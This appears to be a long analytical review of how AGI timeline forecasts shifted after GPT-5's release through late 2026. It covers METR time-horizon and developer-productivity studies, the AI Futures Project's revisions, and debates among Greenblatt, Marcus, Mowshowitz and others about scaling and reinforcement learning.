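Metaculus, a website where members of the public submit probabilities for future events, keeps a running median of forecasts for when AGI will arrive. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog reported the median as February 2033 on 4 September 2026. That figure is a year too late to show how the median moved around GPT-5's release, so no clear shift in August and September 2025 can be tied to the model. Metaculus also uses its own criteria for AGI, so its date is not directly comparable with Kokotajlo's or Lifland's.

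The evidence is better for how other forecasters' views changed over the following year. In the summer of 2025, LEAP, a panel that includes AI experts and superforecasters (forecasters with strong records), answered questions about how large AI's impact would be by 2040. When the panel answered again in April and May 2026, both groups expected a greater impact, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*. Far more than GPT-5's release happened in the nine months between the surveys, so the change can't be attributed to GPT-5 alone.

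Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, saw a similar reversal. He said GPT-5 had been exactly on the existing trend, although the public saw it as a massive flop. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026), recorded in July, he estimated that his own timeline had shortened by about a year since January, and he thought this was fairly typical of people who follow AI closely.

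### The return to earlier dates

During 2026, the AI Futures Project reversed most of its earlier revisions. In April, *Q1 2026 timelines update* gave new medians for the Automated Coder, the point at which a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AGI moved earlier by about a year and a half.

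Kokotajlo and Lifland changed their dates mainly because of METR's newer data. Both had put the current doubling time of the horizon at 5.5 months; Kokotajlo now puts it at 4 months and Lifland at 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes about 1.6 doublings, which at four months each brings his date forward by around six months. Over a third of the total change in his date therefore rests on his judgment of how capable the model seemed.

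By August the group wanted a method that depended less on time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explained that nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. They added two other ways of dating it: one based on AI companies' revenue, and one based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a requirement of 20 for an Automated Coder, which gives

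$$5 \times \log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1} \approx 21\ \text{months}$$

or about May 2028. The group's full model gives an earlier date, because growth speeds up as AI takes over more of the coding. With Kokotajlo's estimates, its uplift version had a median of October 2027 for the Automated Coder, with a 10% chance by November 2026 and a 90% chance by May 2031.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave similar dates, which made him slightly more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for each method and acknowledged that they might have favoured their existing views without realising it. A reader objected that an AI could make programmers many times faster and still be useless without them. The group replied that it expected AI to take over coding gradually, so the speed-up should be a reasonable guide to how close AI was to coding on its own.

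Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved earlier, to November 2028, according to a reader who quoted his figures. His mode moved later, from 2027 to 2028, and his probability of AGI by the end of 2027 fell from 25% to 23%. His forecast therefore became more concentrated around 2028, with less weight on much later dates. The group clarified that its forecasts now assumed AI would develop as fast as was technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown, which could account for part of the change.

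In its August update, the AI Futures Project also raised its estimate of how fast events were moving to 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. Part of the increase came from dropping the mid-2025 benchmark predictions from the calculation, including the SWE-bench forecast that had missed badly, rather than from faster progress.

The largest revision came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. They define this as an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Their estimates of the chance of AGI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

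METR's report on Anthropic was the biggest single cause of the change in dates. The group calculated from it that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would have been otherwise, which put AI's contribution five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, the chance of such a large speed-up by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model. The new dates depend heavily on this estimate. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and the group's methods gave dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028.

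### Todd's scoring

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. He concluded that almost everyone had underestimated how fast AI would progress. Superforecasters and the general public did worst, and AI experts did somewhat better. Only company leaders had been too optimistic, and only slightly.

His own forecasts from the LEAP panel, which he joined in August 2025, show how large the errors were. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. He had given a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027, and it seems to have solved one in September 2026. He did better on the 80% time horizon. Most forecasters expected it to reach three hours by the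 end of 2026, and it did so in April. His prediction of six hours seemed on track.

Todd rated *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, but even it underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

Todd traced many of his errors to not knowing whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, a question the forecasters of August 2025 also faced. He had often forecast something halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one, and the faster trend continued. His scoring counts against the expectation of slower progress behind the later dates of 2025, but it covers benchmarks, revenue and use, and cannot yet show which AGI date was right. Most of the cautious forecasters had correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by then.

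## What training methods and practical use suggested about the pace of progress

The time horizon trend does not explain why progress should continue at the same rate. In August and September 2025, forecasters also argued about how companies were training their models and whether those models helped skilled people work faster.

### Better environments for reinforcement learning

Some readers of Greenblatt's August post thought he had overlooked the quality of the training material. RL on software work requires environments, each with a task, a setting such as a codebase with the tools to change it, and an automatic check. These readers thought companies had rapidly increased the computing power they used for RL but had trained on poor environments because they couldn't get enough good ones in time. They expected capabilities to jump once companies had good environments.

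Greenblatt replied on 3 September in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025). He agreed that better environments would drive a substantial part of progress over the next year or two, but thought they had been improving all along and already explained much of the progress since late 2024. He argued that a steady trend in AI is the sum of many hard-won advances, each of which seems very important to the people working on it. The trend would have slowed without them, so the prospect of another advance is no reason to expect faster progress.

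Greenblatt counted perhaps two advances in about 20 years that had broken the trend: deep learning at scale, starting with the image-recognition network AlexNet, and maybe the scaling up of pretraining that began with GPT-1. That is about one per decade, though he was open to anything from one in 7 years to one in 20. If such advances arrive at random, the chance of at least one in the next three years is about 26% at one per decade, 14% at one in 20 years, and 35% at one in 7. Greenblatt said he still gave some weight to full automation of AI research within a few years partly because another such advance was possible.

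If companies had only just begun to take environments seriously, most of the gains might still be to come. Greenblatt argued that the extra effort would be taken from other work that was probably not much less productive. Progress would jump only if environments were a far better use of resources than the alternatives, and he saw little public evidence that they were.

Greenblatt's cost estimates also suggested gradual improvement. He thought OpenAI might spend around $30 billion in 2025, and a twentieth of that would buy 1.5 million training environments at $1,000 each. Training on one hard programming task might cost $10 to $1,000 in computing power, since the model attempts it hundreds of times, so it would be reasonable to spend a similar amount on building the task. But people would need time to build that many environments. Greenblatt guessed that AI could do the work itself only once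 it had an 80% time horizon of at least 24 hours, which he expected in about three years. Until then, AI would help people build environments, and he expected its contribution to grow gradually.

One LessWrong commenter compared this reasoning to the efficient-market hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect everything investors know, and doubted that it applied to companies short of people and ways to test ideas. This is a weakness in Greenblatt's case, because a company with too few researchers can leave a very good opportunity unused for a year.

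Another possibility was that companies had been botching their largest training runs and would leap ahead once they stopped. Greenblatt thought they would always botch some, because each run is at a new scale and often on new hardware. He also thought avoiding mistakes should increase effective computing power at most fourfold, since a company that kept failing at full scale could train at a quarter of the size until it had solved the problems. He estimated that such an increase would equal about half a year of progress.

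The last counterargument concerned the OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July. According to rumours, the company had found a much better way for AI to check work that has no simple automatic test. Greenblatt guessed that the advance was real but worth less than three months of progress in software engineering. Google DeepMind had done similarly well in the competition, probably without the same method, and checking a written proof is quite different from checking a program. But he thought the method might help with qualities that tests miss, such as whether code is easy to understand.

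Vladimir Nesov, who often writes about AI training on LessWrong, expected the gains from RL to arrive later. In the discussion of *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, he used earlier chatbots to estimate how long companies take to turn a good idea into a leading model. Anthropic had needed a year and a half to catch up with OpenAI, and Google more than two years. If RL also took about two years, companies would start doing it well in 2026 or 2027. This is a rough estimate based on very few companies, but it implies that the modest gains of early 2025 were weak evidence about RL's potential.

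Progress sped up in 2026, which fits Nesov's dates better than Greenblatt's expectation of a steady rate. But better RL was not necessarily the cause. After its investigation at Anthropic, METR attributed most of the continuing speed there to AI automating research.

### Whether GPT-5 tested scaling

On the day Greenblatt published his argument, The New York Times ran Gary Marcus's essay *The Fever Dream of Imminent ‘Superintelligence’ Is Finally Breaking*. Marcus (2025) wrote that GPT-5 "shows decisively that scaling has lost steam". Scaling here means making models better by training them with more data and computing power. Marcus had argued for years that it would not lead to AGI. On his blog, he reported that GPT-5 still had old faults, such as trouble following the rules of chess.

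The journalist Shakeel Hashim criticized the essay for never mentioning that GPT-5 was not a scaled-up model. Marcus replied that GPT-5 was surely larger than GPT-4, the model he was comparing it with, and that OpenAI had repeatedly implied this.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5's final training run probably used less computing power than GPT-4.5's, though OpenAI has not published the figures. Each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* puts the amount needed to continue that pattern at about $10^{27}$ arithmetic operations. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that such a run would need at least 200,000 chips, and probably more, out of the roughly 500,000 OpenAI had at the start of 2025. The run would have tied up about half of OpenAI's chips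 for three months, when it also needed them for experiments and for its users.

Companies previously used about 100 times as much computing power for pretraining as for all later training. Epoch AI estimates that new reasoning methods, which rely on reinforcement learning, let a company cut pretraining roughly tenfold and get the same performance. As an illustration, a model that costs $20 million to pretrain and $2 million to train further could match one that costs $200 million and $2 million. OpenAI probably applied these methods to a smaller model as far as it could in the time available. Doing the same with a model the size of GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments and more training data, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors.

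GPT-5 therefore shows very little about what a much larger training run would achieve. GPT-4.5 is better evidence for Marcus, since it was larger and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably meant it to be GPT-5. A model that used less computing power then beat it at coding and search. This suggests that in 2025 more pretraining improved models less than RL did for the same computing power, which is a much narrower claim than Marcus's.

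The savings also have a limit, so forecasters could not assume that RL would stay as cheap as it had been in early 2025. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the computing power for this later training was growing tenfold every four months. In the example with stages of $20 million and $2 million, one tenfold increase in the later stage would raise the total cost from $22 million to $40 million, and a second would raise it to $220 million. Epoch AI concluded that growth at this rate could not last much more than a year, and that GPT-6 would probably need more computing power than GPT-4.5.

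### Programmers with and without AI

The forecasts with the earliest AGI dates depend on AI speeding up the people who build it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a trial that METR ran to measure how AI affects developers' speed. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The tasks took about two hours each. The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

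Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%.

Becker and colleagues warned against generalizing this result to AI as a whole. The developers knew their projects extremely well, the projects were large and had strict standards, and only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes the result as a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one setting. For forecasters, the gap between the developers' perceived and measured speed may matter more than the 19% slowdown. AI companies often estimate how much AI speeds up their own research by asking staff, who can evidently mistake a slowdown for a speedup.

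The trial's results were hard to reconcile with METR's time horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% time horizon of about an hour, yet the tools built on it slowed people down on tasks of roughly that length. METR looked for an explanation in a follow-up, *Research Update* (2025), published five days after GPT-5's release. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two of the trial's projects. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, roughly as the model's time horizon would predict.

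METR's staff then read 15 of the agent's solutions, and none was good enough for the project to accept without changes. Even the four that passed every test did not include adequate new tests, and most had poor documentation or formatting. The staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a solution that passed, about a third of the time needed to do the task from scratch. The sample was small, the agent was basic, and many software projects are less strict than these two.

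In the forum discussion of *METR Research Update*, one participant called the result a reason not to base timelines heavily on time horizons, but still considered time horizons the best single piece of evidence. How much the result should move a forecast date depends on whether AI's ability to write acceptable code is keeping pace with its test scores. If it lags by a fixed amount, every milestone comes later, but the doubling time stays the same. If the lag is growing, the trend overstates the pace of useful progress. METR thought the two abilities might be improving at a similar pace.

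None of this work involved GPT-5, but a larger METR study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), did. Four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed solutions by five models without knowing who or what had written them. They would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests. That figure is adjusted for inconsistent reviewing, since the maintainers also rejected about a third of the human solutions that their projects had once accepted. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models.

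The share of solutions that maintainers would accept rose more slowly than the automatic scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year, which suggests a widening gap. But METR considers this weak evidence. When it counted only models that led the benchmark at their release, which excludes GPT-5, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

METR also started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who returned from the first trial, and 4% less for 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero effect. The figures probably understate the time saved, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI by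 early 2026 than a year before, but it cannot tell by how much.

METR's other methods give larger and less certain numbers. *Exploratory Transcript Analysis for Estimating Time Savings from Coding Agents* (2026) looked at work that seven METR staff did with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and used a language model to estimate how long it would have taken without AI. The estimates ranged from 1.5 to 13 times as long, but the paper treats these as a soft upper limit on the true gain. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. The first trial is a good reason to be cautious about both results.

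### Conflicting reports of GPT-5 as a coding agent

In September 2025 forecasters had little besides conflicting anecdotes about how useful GPT-5 was for programming. In the comments on *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, one programmer thought it was far above trend and said it could usually test, debug and fix code in his company's codebase, which Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 had almost never managed. Another found it extremely bad at such work compared with Anthropic's models, and at least ten times slower than Sonnet. A third liked it for building prototypes from scratch but trusted Claude more with a large existing codebase.

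Some of the disagreement may come from the software around the model. The enthusiast used GPT-5 through OpenAI's Codex and got much worse results in Cursor. He took this as a sign that OpenAI had trained the model specifically for its own tool.

Another commenter suggested that a team experiences a leap when a model first becomes reliable enough to be useful on its codebase, and sees later releases as minor. At the commenter's workplace, the leap came with a Claude model in 2024. If this pattern is general, steady progress would produce this mixture of excitement and disappointment, and a forecaster could learn little from either reaction.

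### How soon is "imminent"?

People outside the forecasting community drew much stronger conclusions from GPT-5. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the notion of imminent AGI had been harmful and was "now effectively proven wrong". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 31 August that he still thought things were "pretty well on track" for a company to be able to build powerful AI by the end of 2026 and run many copies of it in 2027.

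Anthropic defines powerful AI as a system that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work on its own for days or weeks. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt took this to include full automation of AI research and gave it a probability of about 6% by early 2027. He estimated that for Anthropic's prediction to come true, AI would need to make the company's research engineers nearly three times as fast by June 2026 and five times as fast by September. Staff had recently put the gain at 20–40%. In April 2026, Anthropic published a fourfold productivity figure for Claude Mythos Preview, which would be ahead of that schedule if accurate. Greenblatt said it would be clear by July 2027 whether the prediction was right.

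Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, answered Krishnan and Marcus on 9 September. He thought OpenAI had botched the launch and GPT-5 was only an incremental improvement on o3, but he also considered the model on trend and far better than the original GPT-4. He had already argued in *GPT-5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* that the name and the many smaller releases since GPT-4 were partly to blame for the disappointment. He accepted that GPT-5 made AGI within six months or a year very unlikely. For policy, though, he thought that "imminent" should cover several years, and that one on-trend model could not rule out AGI in that time. His own median for AGI was 2031, which he held loosely, and he found anything from 2028 to 2040 or later defensible.

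Marcus was closer to this than his essay suggested. When Wildeford asked him about AGI in 4 to 15 years, he replied that they might agree on 8 to 15 years, or 2033 to 2040, but that 4 seemed "awfully unlikely". After his August revision, Greenblatt gave full automation of AI research a 45% chance by the start of 2033. His median was therefore near the early end of Marcus's range, though for a different milestone. The two differed much more about the next three or four years.

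Greenblatt thought those years mattered most. In his view, a median of 15 years instead of 6 should barely change what people do about AI risk, since both leave a serious chance of AGI within a decade, but raising the chance of full automation within three years from 20% to 50% should change their strategy substantially. By that standard his own August revision, which took ten percentage points off the probability for the start of 2029, was small. *Why AGI Timeline Research Discourse Might Be Overrated* had similarly argued earlier that much of the benefit of debating timelines had come from getting people to take AGI this century seriously. Great precision may not even be possible, because, as Forethought's *Broad Timelines* points out, people define AGI so vaguely that they might have trouble naming the year it arrived even in hindsight.

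One commenter on Mowshowitz's reply disagreed that the median matters so little. Funders had told him that they would not support research on enhancing human intelligence through genetics, because AGI would arrive before the research could be useful. For work that takes 20 years, a 40% chance of AGI in that time is very different from a 90% chance.
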